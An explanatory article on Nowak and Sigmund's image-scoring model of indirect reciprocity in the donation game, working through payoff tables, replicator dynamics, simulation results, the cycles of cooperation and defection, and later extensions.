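# Image scoring in the donation game: Nowak and Sigmund's model, its cycles of cooperation and defection, and its extensions

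## The donation game and helping by reputation

Image scoring is a way of keeping a record of who helps. Each member of a population has an image score, which rises by one when they help somebody and falls by one when they refuse. Others look at the score before deciding whether to help its owner. Martin Nowak, then a biologist at Oxford, and Karl Sigmund, a mathematician in Vienna, introduced the idea in two 1998 papers, *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* and *The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. They asked whether such a record could make helping benefit the helper among people who will never meet again.

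Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread or die out in a population according to what they earn. Helping leaves the helper with less, so if two people meet only once, a person always does better by refusing. Natural selection, or imitation of whoever does well, should therefore eliminate helpers. Yet people do help strangers. In their review *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (2005) report that in laboratory games a substantial share of players often gave money to partners who could never return it. Many gave far more often when others would learn of the gift, which suggests that reputation matters. Some gave even when nobody would find out, which a theory of reputation does not explain.

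### One encounter

In a donation game, two players are randomly assigned the roles of donor and recipient. The donor can pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, both get nothing. The recipient makes no decision. Biologists measure b and c in fitness (reproductive success), while experimenters measure them in money.

Suppose b = 4 and c = 1, with Ann as the donor and Ben as the recipient. If Ann helps, she ends with −1 and Ben with 4, a combined gain of 3. If she refuses, both end with 0. Ann's payoff is therefore higher if she refuses, whoever Ben is.

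The waste is easier to see when each of them is the donor once. Suppose both decide without knowing the other's choice. The table gives Ann's total, then Ben's.

| | Ben helps | Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann helps** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **Ann refuses** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Ann and Ben each gain 1 by refusing, whatever the other does. So both refuse and get 0, though they would have got 3 each if both had helped. This pair of donation games, with the roles swapped, is the simplest version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The extensions to private, noisy and incomplete information that *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) lists all keep these payoffs.

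### Who pays the helper back

When people play many donation games, refusing is no longer the obvious choice, because someone may return the help. In direct reciprocity, the person who was helped returns it. For example, Ann helps Ben today and Ben helps Ann next week. Ann gives up 1 for a possible gain of 4, so helping is worthwhile if the chance of a return exceeds one in four. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit for tat, in which a player helps in the first round and then does whatever the partner did in the previous round. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton made it famous in 1981 with computer simulations in which it prevailed.

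In indirect reciprocity, someone other than the recipient returns the help. Carol saw Ann help Ben, or heard about it, and later helps Ann when she has the chance. Ann's calculation hardly changes, since a benefit of 4 is worth the same to her from Carol as from Ben. She gains by helping if it raises the number of acts of help she can expect later by more than c/b, here a quarter.

The information does change. Ben knows first-hand what Ann did for him, but Carol must have seen it or heard about it. *The basis of morality*, an essay by Sigmund (2015) on the idea's history, repeats a colleague's summary that direct reciprocity needs a face and indirect reciprocity needs a name.

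Economists have studied some cruder methods that keep no record of individuals, and Nowak and Sigmund's 2005 review explains why they work badly. If each player helps everyone until somebody refuses them and then never helps again, the original offender feels the consequences only after many rounds, and many innocent people feel them first. If everyone instead stops helping at the first refusal anywhere in the population, a single slip ends all cooperation. Players can direct the punishment at the person who refused only if they know who that was.

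The 1998 papers exclude direct reciprocity to isolate the effect of reputation. Players go through many rounds, but the chance of meeting the same partner again is negligible. Nowak and Sigmund call this an idealisation, since direct and indirect reciprocity occur together in any real community. This simplification matters most in small groups. *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, Sigmund's 2015 review of the theory, recounts Gilbert Roberts's 2005 objection that people in a small population meet repeatedly, and that if they do so often enough, strategies that rely on first-hand experience displace those that rely on a simple score.

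Indirect reciprocity comes in two forms. In downstream reciprocity, Ann helps Ben, and Carol rewards Ann for it. In upstream reciprocity, Ann helps Ben, and Ben then helps Carol because he was helped, as when someone holds a door open because another person has just held one for them. (Some authors, including Sigmund in a review of the theory, swap the two labels.) Experimenters have found plenty of upstream reciprocity, but it is harder to explain how it benefits the helper. Ben's gratitude goes to whoever comes next, including people who never help, so a person who only takes receives as much as anyone else and gives up nothing. Downstream help goes to people with a good record, which a person who only takes soon lacks. Image scoring is a theory of downstream reciprocity.

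### Before 1998

In the 1971 paper that founded the theory of reciprocal altruism, the biologist Robert Trivers mentioned a "generalised altruism" in which the return goes to a third party. This is now called upstream reciprocity, in which someone who has benefited from an altruistic act helps a person who had no part in it. By 1985 Trivers was also speculating about a sense of justice in a species whose members may get their return from third parties.

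Richard Alexander, another biologist, coined the term indirect reciprocity. In *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), he defined it as the case where the "return is expected from someone other than the recipient of the beneficence". It involves reputation and status, with everyone in the group continually assessing everyone else. Alexander claimed that moral systems, by which he meant standards of conduct, are systems of indirect reciprocity. On this view, helping is an investment, even if the helper doesn't see it that way. As Sigmund points out, Alexander's concept also included the benefit a helper gets when his group does well against rival groups, which later work on indirect reciprocity has mostly dropped.

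Alexander gave two examples of how the return might reach the helper. One is a loop in which A helps B, B helps C, and C helps A. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed such loops in 1989 and found them fragile, because they work only if they are small, closed and long-lasting.

Helping is harder to sustain in a larger ring. Suppose n people stand in a ring and each helps the next one every round, as long as they keep receiving help themselves. Let w be the chance that another round follows. A member who quits saves c in every round from then on, but stops receiving b once the stoppage has travelled round the ring, which takes n − 1 rounds. Quitting leaves the member worse off only if wⁿ⁻¹ × b is larger than c. With b = 4, c = 1 and w = 0.8 (five rounds on average), a ring of seven holds, since 0.8⁶ × 4 is about 1.05, but a ring of eight falls apart, since 0.8⁷ × 4 is about 0.84. This calculation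 assumes that nobody moves away or makes a mistake, either of which would make helping harder to sustain.

Boyd and Richerson's model gave a pessimistic result, which Nowak and Sigmund attribute to its lack of image scores. This explanation seems right, if incomplete. Members of a ring respond only to whether they themselves were helped, so a refusal to help must pass through everyone in the ring before it affects the person who refused. With image scores, that person's next potential donor can respond at once.

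In Alexander's other example, A helps B, C sees this and later helps A, and A then helps C. Reputation leads C to pick A as a reliable partner, and after that the two help each other directly. In 1992 Gregory Pollock and Lee Dugatkin turned this into a strategy called "observer tit for tat". It plays tit for tat against a regular partner, except that it refuses in the first round if it last saw that partner refusing somebody else. Reputation matters only in that first round. If partners never meet twice, though, every round is a first round, and observer tit for tat becomes almost exactly the strategy at the centre of the 1998 papers.

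### Three strategies

The discriminator strategy helps recipients with a good score and refuses those with a bad one. Much of the analysis uses only two scores. A player is good after helping and bad after refusing, and a newcomer is usually assumed to be good. The 1998 simulation keeps the whole range of numbers and lets players differ in how high a score they require before helping. The other two strategies do not depend on scores.

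| Strategy | Share of the population | Helps | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | x | everyone | ALLC, indiscriminate altruist |
| Unconditional defector | y | no one | ALLD |
| Discriminator | z | recipients with a good score | CondC, conditional cooperator |

The three shares add up to 1. Nowak and Sigmund write them as x1, x2 and x3 in *The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. In the other 1998 paper they use x for the discriminators and z for the unconditional cooperators, the reverse of the table's notation.

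Suppose a discriminator meets a newcomer and helps, giving up 1, and has a good score. Next she meets a man who refused to help somebody in the previous round. She refuses him and saves 1, but her own score is now bad because an image score records only what the donor did. If the next person who could help her is also a discriminator, she misses a benefit of 4, so punishing the defector leaves her 3 worse off than helping him would have.

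Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, class image scoring as a first-order norm because it judges donors only by their actions. In 1986, the economist Robert Sugden proposed a more lenient idea, "standing", under which refusing to help someone with a bad reputation does not harm one's own.

### How strategies spread

Nobody in these models has to reason about any of this. Players who collect more payoff leave more offspring, who behave as their parents did, or else other players copy them. In both cases strategies that earn more than the average become more common. The replicator equation puts this into a formula. For the unconditional cooperators it reads

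dx/dt = x × (Px − P)

where dx/dt is the speed at which their share changes, Px is their payoff and P is the average payoff in the whole population, P = xPx + yPy + zPz. The equations for y and z have the same form. In words, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its present size times its lead over the average, and it shrinks if the lead is negative.

Suppose a population is half cooperators and half defectors, and everyone is donor once and recipient once per round. Half of all donors help, so each player receives 2 on average. Cooperators lose 1 by helping and end up with 1, while defectors end up with 2, so the average payoff is 1.5. The cooperators' share therefore changes at the rate 0.5 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.25. When their share has fallen to a tenth, cooperators earn −0.6 and defectors 0.4. The cooperators' share is still falling, and the average payoff has dropped from 1.5 to 0.3.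 Selection lowers everyone's payoff here because it depends on the difference between the strategies' payoffs, not the total.

The equation depends only on differences in payoff, so shifting all three payoffs by the same amount does not change the outcome. Nowak and Sigmund use this to set the defectors' payoff to zero. The equation also has no mutation, so a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero unless it is introduced from outside.

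A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can invade by selection. Wei and colleagues write this condition as W(p|p) > W(p′|p) for every possible p′, meaning that in a population of p-players, a p-player must earn more than a rare p′-player. Defectors meet the condition, since a lone cooperator among them loses 1 every round, a lone discriminator loses 1 in the first round, and neither gets anything back. Unconditional cooperators don't meet it, since a lone defector among them earns 4 a round while they earn 3.

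In a population of discriminators playing five rounds with public records, each player earns 3 a round, or 15 in all. A rare defector earns 4 in the first round, before it has a record, and nothing afterwards, so defectors cannot invade. A rare unconditional cooperator helps everybody, as the discriminators are all doing, and also earns 15. Because of this tie, discriminators do not do strictly better than every rare alternative. When Nowak and Sigmund describe discriminators as evolutionarily stable, they are comparing them only with defectors.

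When strategies earn the same payoff, their shares change by drift, meaning that some players leave more descendants than others by chance. Suppose one unconditional cooperator joins 99 discriminators. Selection neither favors nor opposes the newcomer, so each of the 100 players has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of the entire later population. The cooperator's line will probably die out, but it has a 1 in 100 chance of replacing everyone. Defectors can return well before that happens, because each discriminator replaced by an unconditional cooperator leaves one fewer player who would refuse to help a defector. In the 1998 simulation, defectors came back once enough discriminators had gone.

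## The 1998 simulation: helping by image score

Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players over successive generations. Each player has an image score, a whole number from −5 to +5 that every other player can see, and a threshold, k, a whole number from −5 to +6 that stays the same for life. A donor helps if the recipient's score is at least as high as the donor's k.

Scores run from −5 to +5, so a player with k = −5 helps everyone and a player with k = +6 helps no one. Between these extremes, a higher k makes a player stricter. At k = 0 a player helps newcomers, whose score is 0, and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused. At k = −1 a player also helps those who have refused once more than they have helped. At k = +1 a player refuses newcomers and helps only those who have helped more often than they have refused.

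Nowak and Sigmund call thresholds of 0 or less cooperative, because players with these thresholds help newcomers, whose score is 0. In a population of such players, every donor helps. If all the thresholds are +1 or more, every donor refuses, because scores start at 0 and can rise only when someone helps. A population of k = +1 players therefore behaves like a population of k = +6 players until a player with a threshold of 0 or less enters.

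### One generation

The program starts with a random mix of thresholds and then repeats four steps.

1. It sets every player's score to 0. Children inherit their parent's threshold but not their parent's reputation.
2. It draws two players at random, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor compares the recipient's score with k and helps or refuses.
3. It updates the donor's score and, if the donor helped, both players' payoffs, with c = 0.1 and b = 1.
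4. After 125 such pairs, the players leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the next generation begins.

With 125 pairs among 100 players, each player has 2.5 encounters on average, as donor or recipient. The recipient of help gains ten times what the donor loses. The program also adds 0.1 to payoffs in each interaction to avoid negative totals, because a player's total determines how many children it leaves.

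Five encounters among five players show the rules at work.

| Encounter | Donor | Recipient | Decision | Donor's new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben, k = +6 | Ann, score 0 | refuses | −1 |
| 2 | Ann, k = 0 | Carol, score 0 | helps | +1 |
| 3 | Carol, k = 0 | Ben, score −1 | refuses | −1 |
| 4 | Dan, k = −5 | Ben, score −1 | helps | +1 |
| 5 | Eve, k = +1 | Ann, score +1 | helps | +1 |

Ann has paid 0.1 and received 1, so she has 0.9. Ben and Carol have 1 each, and Dan and Eve have −0.1 each. If both participants in each encounter receive the extra 0.1, the totals become 1.2 for Ann, 1.3 for Ben, 1.2 for Carol and 0 for Dan and Eve. Ben never helped anyone, but he would expect the most children if the generation ended here, because Dan helped him. A donor with k = 0 in Dan's place would have refused, and Ben would have finished with 0.3.

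Carol's score is now the same as Ben's, although she refused only him. If the fifth draw had paired Eve with Carol, Eve would have refused her. The long scale gives discriminators some protection, though. Ann's score is +1, so if she now refuses Ben it drops to 0, and players with k = 0 will still help her. With only two scores, good and bad, that one refusal would make her score bad.

Dan and Eve were also unlucky, since the program never drew them as recipients. With 125 pairs, about 28 players in 100 are never drawn as recipients, including about 8 who are never drawn at all and so leave no children whatever their threshold. Chance therefore strongly affects who reproduces, which is one reason Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein later objected that drift was driving the result.

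### A run without mutation

If children always copy their parents exactly, one threshold eventually takes over the population. In Nowak and Sigmund's published run, the thresholds −1, 0, +2 and +5 had become more common after 10 generations. Strict players probably did well at first because there were many generous ones to exploit. After 20 generations the thresholds −4, −1 and 0 dominated. By generation 150 nearly everyone had k = 0, and after 166 generations every other threshold had died out.

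The victory of k = 0, the strictest of the cooperative thresholds, shows little by itself. Some threshold has to win in a finite population without mutation, even if selection does nothing, and because six of the twelve thresholds are cooperative, chance alone would produce a cooperative winner about half the time. Once the players who refuse newcomers had gone, the remaining players all helped each other and earned the same, so the final victory of k = 0 over −1 and −4 was mostly luck.

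More importantly, cooperation wins more often as the number of encounters per generation goes up. Luck alone wouldn't produce that pattern, but we would expect it if donors need time to find out who refuses. *Evolution of cooperation via indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (Janssen, 2010) provides code for a model of this kind, which readers can use for their own runs.

### Ten million generations

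Mutation makes the test harder because it keeps bringing back strategies that have died out. In the longer simulation, each child has a probability of 0.001 of adopting a random threshold instead of its parent's. In a population of 100, that produces about one mutant every ten generations, or a million over the run's ten million generations. Nowak and Sigmund also raised the number of pairs to 300, so each player has six encounters on average, three as donor and three as recipient.

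The population never stabilizes. Discriminators with k = 0 or −1 dominate for a while, until players with k = −4 or −5 become common by drift. Defectors with k = 4 or 5 then invade, and strict discriminators eventually displace them. The average threshold falls slowly as the population grows more generous, rises sharply when defectors take over, and then returns to about 0.

The slow part is drift, because players with k = 0 and k = −5 earn the same while everyone helps. Their payoffs differ only when a defector arrives. The table below gives a single defector's expected payoff when all other players have the same threshold, with 300 pairs per generation and without the added 0.1. The other players earn about 2.70 each, since they receive help three times and give it three times.

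| Threshold of everyone else | Refusals before donors stop helping the defector | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| −2 | 3 | 2.33 |
| −3 | 4 | 2.68 |
| −4 | 5 | 2.87 |
| −5 | never | 3.00 |

A defector does badly among players with k = 0 and earns about as much as the others when they have k = −3. It earns more than the players around it only when their threshold is −4 or −5, the two values that Nowak and Sigmund describe as too cooperative. Players with k = −4 are not strictly unconditional cooperators, since they would refuse somebody whose score had reached −5. But a player has only about three turns as donor in a lifetime, so few defectors reach that score.

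Returning from defection to cooperation is harder. When everyone has k = +6, a lone player with k = 0 helps recipients who have not yet had a chance to refuse anybody, losing about 0.1 in payoff over a lifetime and getting nothing in return. Discriminators must become fairly common by chance before they do better than defectors. The formula from Nowak and Sigmund's simplified model gives a threshold of about 14% for this run.

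The full range of thresholds provides an easier route to cooperation. Where nobody helps, all thresholds from +1 to +6 earn the same, so the population can drift among them, and at some point most players may have k = +1, which means they help only recipients with a positive score. If a single mutant with k = 0 appears and helps a newcomer, its score rises to +1 and the others start helping it. On average the mutant then gains at least 0.45 and gives up about 0.1, so selection favours it even when it is alone. The version with two scores lacks this route because it has no strategy like k = +1.

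Nowak and Sigmund found that cooperative populations lasted much longer when they removed unconditional cooperators from the simulation, but they don't give a figure. In this model, unconditional cooperators do the most harm to cooperation in the long run because they replace discriminators.

### Why two encounters can be enough

Cooperation can hold even if each player has only about two encounters in a lifetime. This is surprising, because defecting hurts a player only if he is a donor first, so that others see him refuse, and a recipient later. With two encounters, the chance of that order is one in four.

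Suppose everyone has k = 0 except one defector, and compare his payoff with that of an ordinary player for each order of roles.

| Roles, in order | Player with k = 0 | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| donor, donor | −0.2 | 0 |
| donor, recipient | 0.9 | 0 |
| recipient, donor | 0.9 | 1 |
| recipient, recipient | 2 | 2 |
| **Average** | **0.9** | **0.75** |

The defector does better in two of the four cases, but only by 0.1 or 0.2. In the one case where he refuses to help and is later refused help himself, he does worse by 0.9. Over a lifetime he saves c on average, because he is a donor once on average, and he loses b a quarter of the time. Defection therefore fails if b/4 is greater than c. This condition holds easily with b = 1 and c = 0.1. With b = 4 and c = 1 the two sides are equal, so the claim about two encounters depends on c being small relative to b.

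Nowak and Sigmund's simplified model gives an even lower number, about 1.2 rounds per lifetime for the same b and c, where a round is one encounter in one of the two roles. In that model, there is a fixed chance of another round after each one, so the number of rounds varies between players. At an average of 1.2, more than 80% of players have a single encounter and no reason to care about their reputation. A few have many encounters, and defectors lose enough in those long lives to offset what they save in the short ones.

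Both calculations start from a population in which everyone else already discriminates. They show when defectors can't invade, which is easier than showing how discriminators become established in the first place. That is harder when there are few encounters, because reputation has less time to matter and discriminators need a larger share of the population before they gain anything.

With more encounters, repeat meetings are no longer quite negligible. At six encounters per life, about 16 players in 100 meet the same partner twice. Direct reciprocity still plays no role, because donors in the simulation look only at the recipient's score.

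### Looking at one's own score as well

In the model so far, a donor considers only the recipient's score. But a player with a good reputation might see no need to improve it, and a player with a bad one might be keen to repair it. Nowak and Sigmund tested both ideas by giving each player a second threshold, h, for the player's own score.

A player with an "and" strategy helps if the recipient's score is at least k and the player's own score is below h, so they help deserving people only when they need to improve their own reputation. A player with an "or" strategy helps if either condition holds, so they always help deserving people, and help anybody when their own reputation is low.

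| Strategies | Knowledge of scores | Players | Pairs per generation | Share of encounters in which the donor helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" | full | 100 | 500 | 55% |
| "And" | partial | 20 | 200 | 57% |
| "Or" | full | 100 | 500 | 70% |
| "Or" | partial | 20 | 200 | 80% |

With full knowledge, the most common "and" strategy was k = 0 with h = 1. A newcomer with this strategy starts with a score of 0, helps, and rises to 1. On its next turn as donor it refuses, whoever the recipient is, and falls back to 0, and then it helps again. Its score never becomes negative, so everyone always qualifies for help, yet each donor refuses every other time. A population of only such players would help in 55% of encounters, because a player who is the donor an odd number of times helps once more than it refuses. The simulation also produced 55%, although other strategies were present.

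These players fall short of full cooperation because they give only the minimum help needed to keep their reputations intact, not because of cheats or misunderstandings. As a result, the population misses out on nearly half of what it could have gained.

When players see only some of each other's acts, the most common "and" strategy has h = 4 instead. Because some acts of help go unnoticed, players benefit from helping more often than they would need to if everyone saw every act.

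The "or" strategies produce more help but also more exploitation. Most of the population had k of 0 or less, yet the most common single strategy was unconditional defection, with k = 6 and h = −5. Donors trying to repair a low score help anyone, including defectors, so a minority of defectors can evidently thrive even when levels of help are high.

The rates in the table are higher with partial knowledge than with full knowledge, at 57% compared with 55% and 80% compared with 70%. But the runs with partial knowledge also had 20 players instead of 100 and an average of 20 encounters per player instead of 10. Both changes make cooperation easier, so the higher rates don't show that missing information promotes helping.

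Nowak and Sigmund also tried strategies that depend only on the player's own score, not the recipient's. Donors then helped in less than 0.1% of encounters. If donors ignore recipients' scores, a good score brings its owner no help, so players gain nothing from raising their scores. Of all the runs, this one gives the clearest evidence that helping in the model depends on donors treating recipients differently according to their record.

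### Mixed starting scores and the number 0.7380

In the simulations, everyone always starts with an image score of 0. In a short side calculation jokingly titled "A universal constant of nature", Nowak and Sigmund considered other starting scores. They assumed that everyone has the strategy k = 0, that scores can be any whole number, and that the population is so large that chance plays no role.

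Let xᵢ be the share of players with score i, and φ the share with a score of 0 or more. In each round half the players are recipients and keep their score. The other half are donors, who meet someone with a score of 0 or more with probability φ, help, and move up by one. Otherwise they refuse and move down by one. The new share with score i is therefore

xᵢ′ = ½ [xᵢ + φ xᵢ₋₁ + (1 − φ) xᵢ₊₁]

If everyone starts at 0 or above, then φ = 1 and everyone helps forever. If everyone starts below 0, then φ = 0 and nobody ever helps, even though every player would help someone with a score of 0 or above. When starting scores are mixed, players with negative scores still help whenever they meet someone with a good score, which improves their own, so they are not defectors.

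Nowak and Sigmund found numerically that the population can end up in full cooperation only if no more than 0.7380294688360 of the players (almost three quarters) start with image scores below 0.

Nowak and Sigmund don't say which starting scores their tipping point of 0.738 refers to, and the tipping point depends on those scores. Suppose the low scorers all start at −1 and everybody else at 0. The equation is then symmetrical, because swapping each score i for −1 − i turns helping into refusing and leaves everything else unchanged. The tipping point must therefore be exactly one half. To get a number as high as 0.738, the players with good records need a safety margin, with starting scores above 0.

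The constant appears to apply to the starting population that most favours cooperation, in which the low scorers are all at −1, one good deed away from a good score, and the rest are so far above 0 that they won't fall below it for a very long time. From that start, the equation leads to cooperation if 72% of players begin at −1 and to defection if 75% do, and the published constant lies between the two. If so, the constant is an upper limit on the share of low scorers from which cooperation can recover. A population whose low scorers are below −1, or whose high scorers are only just above the threshold, needs more players with good records to recover.

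No later paper seems to have derived the number or explained its value. Theorists have mostly stopped using the long scale. Tanabe, Suzuki and Masuda (2012), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Trinary Reputations*, point out that most analyses allow only good and bad reputations because this keeps the mathematics manageable. They add that image scoring is unstable in such models, even though people in experiments seem to use it. When they added a third value, cooperation became possible with image scoring under some mild conditions.

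## The two-score model: why cooperation rises and falls

So much happens by chance in the 1998 simulation that it is hard to tell which step of the cycle causes the next. In *The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund therefore built a smaller model that they could solve exactly. It keeps only the good and bad scores and the three basic strategies. The population shares are x for unconditional cooperators, y for unconditional defectors and z for discriminators. In each round, every player is a donor once and a recipient once. Nobody makes mistakes, everybody knows all the scores, and the population is so large that luck averages out.

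All players live for the same number of rounds, N. Most of the analysis uses N = 2, the fewest rounds in which a player can benefit from a reputation. Nobody has a record in the first round, so discriminators have to guess. They assume with probability p that a stranger is good, so p measures their trust.

### How bad scores spread

Let gₙ be the chance that a discriminator helps in round n. In round 1 it is p. In any later round she helps if her recipient is good, and a good recipient is either a cooperator or a discriminator who helped in the round before. This gives

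gₙ = x + z × gₙ₋₁

and, after repeated substitution,

gₙ = x/(x + y) + zⁿ⁻¹ × (p − x/(x + y)).

Suppose 40% of the players are cooperators, 10% are defectors and 50% are discriminators, who trust every stranger (p = 1). In round 1 all discriminators help. In round 2 they help with probability 0.9, because the defectors refused to help in round 1. The probability falls to 0.85 in round 3 and 0.825 in round 4, and keeps falling towards 0.8.

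Although only a tenth of the population never helps, a fifth eventually has a bad score. The other players with bad scores are discriminators who refused to help a defector, or who refused another discriminator who had done so. In the long run discriminators help with probability x/(x + y). This is also the cooperators' share among players who ignore scores, so discriminators help exactly as often as the average player in that group.

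### Payoffs over two rounds

A life of two rounds needs only g₁ = p and g₂ = x + pz.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | b(x + pz) − c | b(x + z) − c |
| **Defector** | b(x + pz) | bx |
| **Discriminator** | b(x + pz) − cp | b(x + pz) − c(x + pz) |

In round 1 everyone receives the same help, because nobody has a record. In round 2 cooperators receive help from all other cooperators and discriminators, while defectors receive it only from cooperators. A discriminator receives help from other discriminators only if she helped her first recipient.

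Since only differences in payoff matter, we can subtract the defectors' total from all three. This leaves

- cooperators: bz − 2c
- defectors: 0
- discriminators: p(bz − c) − c(x + pz).

These formulas are easier to read as the value of each act of help. Helping in round 1 costs c and brings a benefit b in round 2 from each discriminator one meets, so it is worth bz − c. Helping in round 2 costs c and brings nothing, because the game is over. With b = 4 and c = 1, these values are 4z − 1 and −1. Cooperators help in both rounds, so they get 4z − 2.

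Cooperators therefore earn more than defectors only if discriminators make up more than half the population, or in general more than 2c/b.

### Wary discriminators go in circles

Suppose discriminators trust strangers only sometimes, so that p lies between 0 and 1. It helps to compare a discriminator with the average player who ignores scores. Let r = x/(x + y) be the cooperators' share among the players who ignore scores. The average such player helps with probability r in each round. A discriminator helps with probability p in round 1 and r + z(p − r) in round 2, so she helps more often by p − r and then by z(p − r). Valuing these extra acts as above, she earns

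(p − r)(4z − 1) − z(p − r) = (p − r)(3z − 1)

more than the average player who ignores scores. This is zero if z = 1/3, whatever the other shares are. In general the boundary is c/(b − c), which follows from the same calculation with b and c left in.

As long as discriminators make up more than a third of the population, two rules determine how it changes. Cooperators increase relative to defectors when z is above 1/2 and decrease relative to them when z is below 1/2. Discriminators become more common when r is below p and less common when r is above p.

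All three strategies earn the same where z = 1/2 and r = p. With p = 0.8, this means 40% cooperators, 10% defectors and 50% discriminators. A population that starts elsewhere above the one-third line circles this point forever without getting closer to it. Here is one such loop, calculated from the two payoff differences.

| Cooperators | Defectors | Discriminators | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
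| 32% | 8% | 60% | Cooperators outgrow defectors |
| 47% | 3% | 50% | Discriminators keep declining, and defectors start to recover |
| 46% | 11% | 43% | Defectors spread, and discriminators start to recover |
| 29% | 21% | 50% | Discriminators keep growing, and defectors decline back to 8% |

Averaged over time, the shares on every loop equal those at the central point. Defectors never disappear and never win.

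Nowak and Sigmund draw such results in a triangle, where each point stands for one mixture of the three strategies. With the discriminators' corner at the top, the defectors' at the bottom left and the cooperators' at the bottom right, the height of a point is the share of discriminators, and points on the right-hand edge are populations without defectors. For wary discriminators, a horizontal line at a height of one third divides the triangle. Above the line, the mixture moves clockwise in closed loops around a point at half height, while below it every path leads to the defectors' corner.

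A chance event, such as the death of many discriminators at once, moves the population to a different loop, which may be wider, and nothing pulls it back. After enough such shocks, the population crosses the one-third line and ends in all-out defection. In the model with wary discriminators, selection alone already makes cooperation rise and fall, but the final collapse still requires chance.

Wariness also weakens cooperation when there are no defectors. In that case r = 1, which is above p, so discriminators decline to a third of the population, well short of the half needed to keep defectors out. They decline because they get a bad score when they turn away a harmless stranger, which cooperators never do.

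### Why selection favours trust

Discriminators' trust is itself something that selection can change. Nowak and Sigmund added a second type of discriminator, who differs from the first only in trusting strangers with probability ρ instead of p. The first type then earns

(p − ρ)(bz − c)

more than the second over a lifetime, where z now counts both types.

The formula contains only the value of helping in round 1 because both types look at scores from round 2 onwards and so help equally often. A type with a higher p loses c more often in round 1, but it also has a good score more often in round 2, which is worth b whenever the next donor is a discriminator. If discriminators of both types make up 60% of the population, a type with p = 0.9 earns 0.4 × (2.4 − 1) = 0.56 more than a type with p = 0.5.

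The more trusting type spreads whenever the discriminators' total share is above c/b, which is one quarter here. Below that share the more suspicious type does better, but discriminators are then losing to defectors. Wherever discriminators are not losing to defectors, each mutant with a higher p replaces the type before it, until p reaches 1. Nowak and Sigmund compare the first act of help to an "entrance fee" for the club of good players.

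This argument depends on strangers being new players, whose first act everyone is about to judge. It shows that trusting a newcomer benefits the donor by improving the donor's reputation, however the newcomer turns out to behave.

### Full trust and the three zones

With p = 1 the payoffs for b = 4 and c = 1 become

- cooperators: 4z − 2
- defectors: 0
- discriminators: 4z − 2 + y.

When players live for only two rounds, discriminators do better than cooperators whenever there are any defectors, because they save 1 by refusing to help each defector they meet in round 2. Refusing gives them a bad score, but no later round remains in which it could matter. Without defectors, discriminators and cooperators both help everybody and earn the same. Every mixture of the two is then an equilibrium, and only random drift changes their shares.

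Suppose drift has brought the population to some mixture of cooperators and discriminators, and a few defectors appear. They multiply if z is below 1/2. The discriminators' share changes at the rate

dz/dt = z × y × (3z − 1)

so it grows if z is above 1/3 and shrinks if it is below. Together, the two boundaries create three zones.

If discriminators make up more than half the population, defectors earn less than the others from the start and disappear. If discriminators make up less than a third, defectors multiply until only they remain. Discriminators decline more slowly than cooperators. For example, if discriminators start at 30%, they are down to about 21% by the time cooperators have dropped from 70% to 10%, and defectors have reached 69%.

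If discriminators start at between 1/3 and 1/2 of the population, defectors multiply at first. In a population of 60% cooperators and 40% discriminators, each player earns 6 over the two rounds. The first defectors earn 6.4, because the many cooperators still help them in round 2. But as defectors spread, they displace mostly cooperators, whose help they depend on. When defectors reach 13%, the population has 39% cooperators and 48% discriminators. Discriminators now earn about 5.11, defectors 5.05 and cooperators 4.98. The discriminators' share keeps growing, and once it exceeds one half, defectors earn less than cooperators as well and eventually die out.

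Nowak and Sigmund call this a Pyrrhic victory for the defectors. They leave behind a population with more discriminators than it had before they came, and the model gives the exact number. The mathematician Josef Hofbauer pointed out to them that the quantity

x × ((b − c)z − c) / z²

does not change as the population moves. Comparing its value before the first defectors arrive and after the last have gone gives a simple rule:

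1/z before + 1/z after = b/c.

With b/c = 4, a population that starts with 40% discriminators ends with 67%, because the reciprocals of the two shares add up to b/c (2.5 + 1.5 = 4). The table shows invasions that start with very few defectors.

| Discriminators before | Defectors at their peak | Discriminators after |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.5% | 56% |
| 40% | 13% | 67% |
| 35% | 40% | 87.5% |
| 34% | 51% | 94% |

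Above the one-third line, invasions are larger and recoveries stronger the closer the population is to it. With 34% discriminators, defectors briefly become the majority but still lose. The population ends up almost entirely discriminating if it is one percentage point above the line, and entirely defecting if it is one point below.

In the triangle, the loops of the wary discriminators have now opened. Their central point has moved to the right-hand edge, at half height. Paths leave that edge at a height between 1/3 and 1/2, swing left towards the defectors' corner, and return to the edge above 1/2. A horizontal line at 1/3 still separates these paths from those that end in defection. (In one place, the working-paper version of the article prints the height of that line as b/(b − c), which would be above 1. The correct value is c/(b − c).)

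### Defectors who try too often

Defectors can take over only if they arrive when the discriminators' share of the population is below a third. To get there from above one half, the share has to drift down through the middle zone, which is c(b − 2c)/(b(b − c)) wide, or one sixth in the example. If defectors arrive while the share is in the middle zone, their invasion fails and pushes it back above one half, and the drift has to start again. Cooperation is therefore sturdier when defectors try to invade more often, as Sigmund (1998) notes in *Complex Adaptive Systems and the Evolution of Reciprocation*.

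The defectors are separate mutants with no common plan, so none of them could hold back to improve the others' chances. Each mutant that appears in the middle zone does well at first because it earns more than the players around it, but that success later hurts its descendants.

How rare the attempts must be depends on the size of the population. If each child copies a randomly chosen parent, the discriminators' share in a population of 100 changes by about five percentage points per generation, and drifting across the middle zone takes on the order of ten generations. In a population of 10,000 the steps are a tenth as large, and the crossing takes on the order of a thousand generations. A large population therefore gives defectors far more chances to appear and fail, both because the crossing takes longer and because more mutants arise in each generation.

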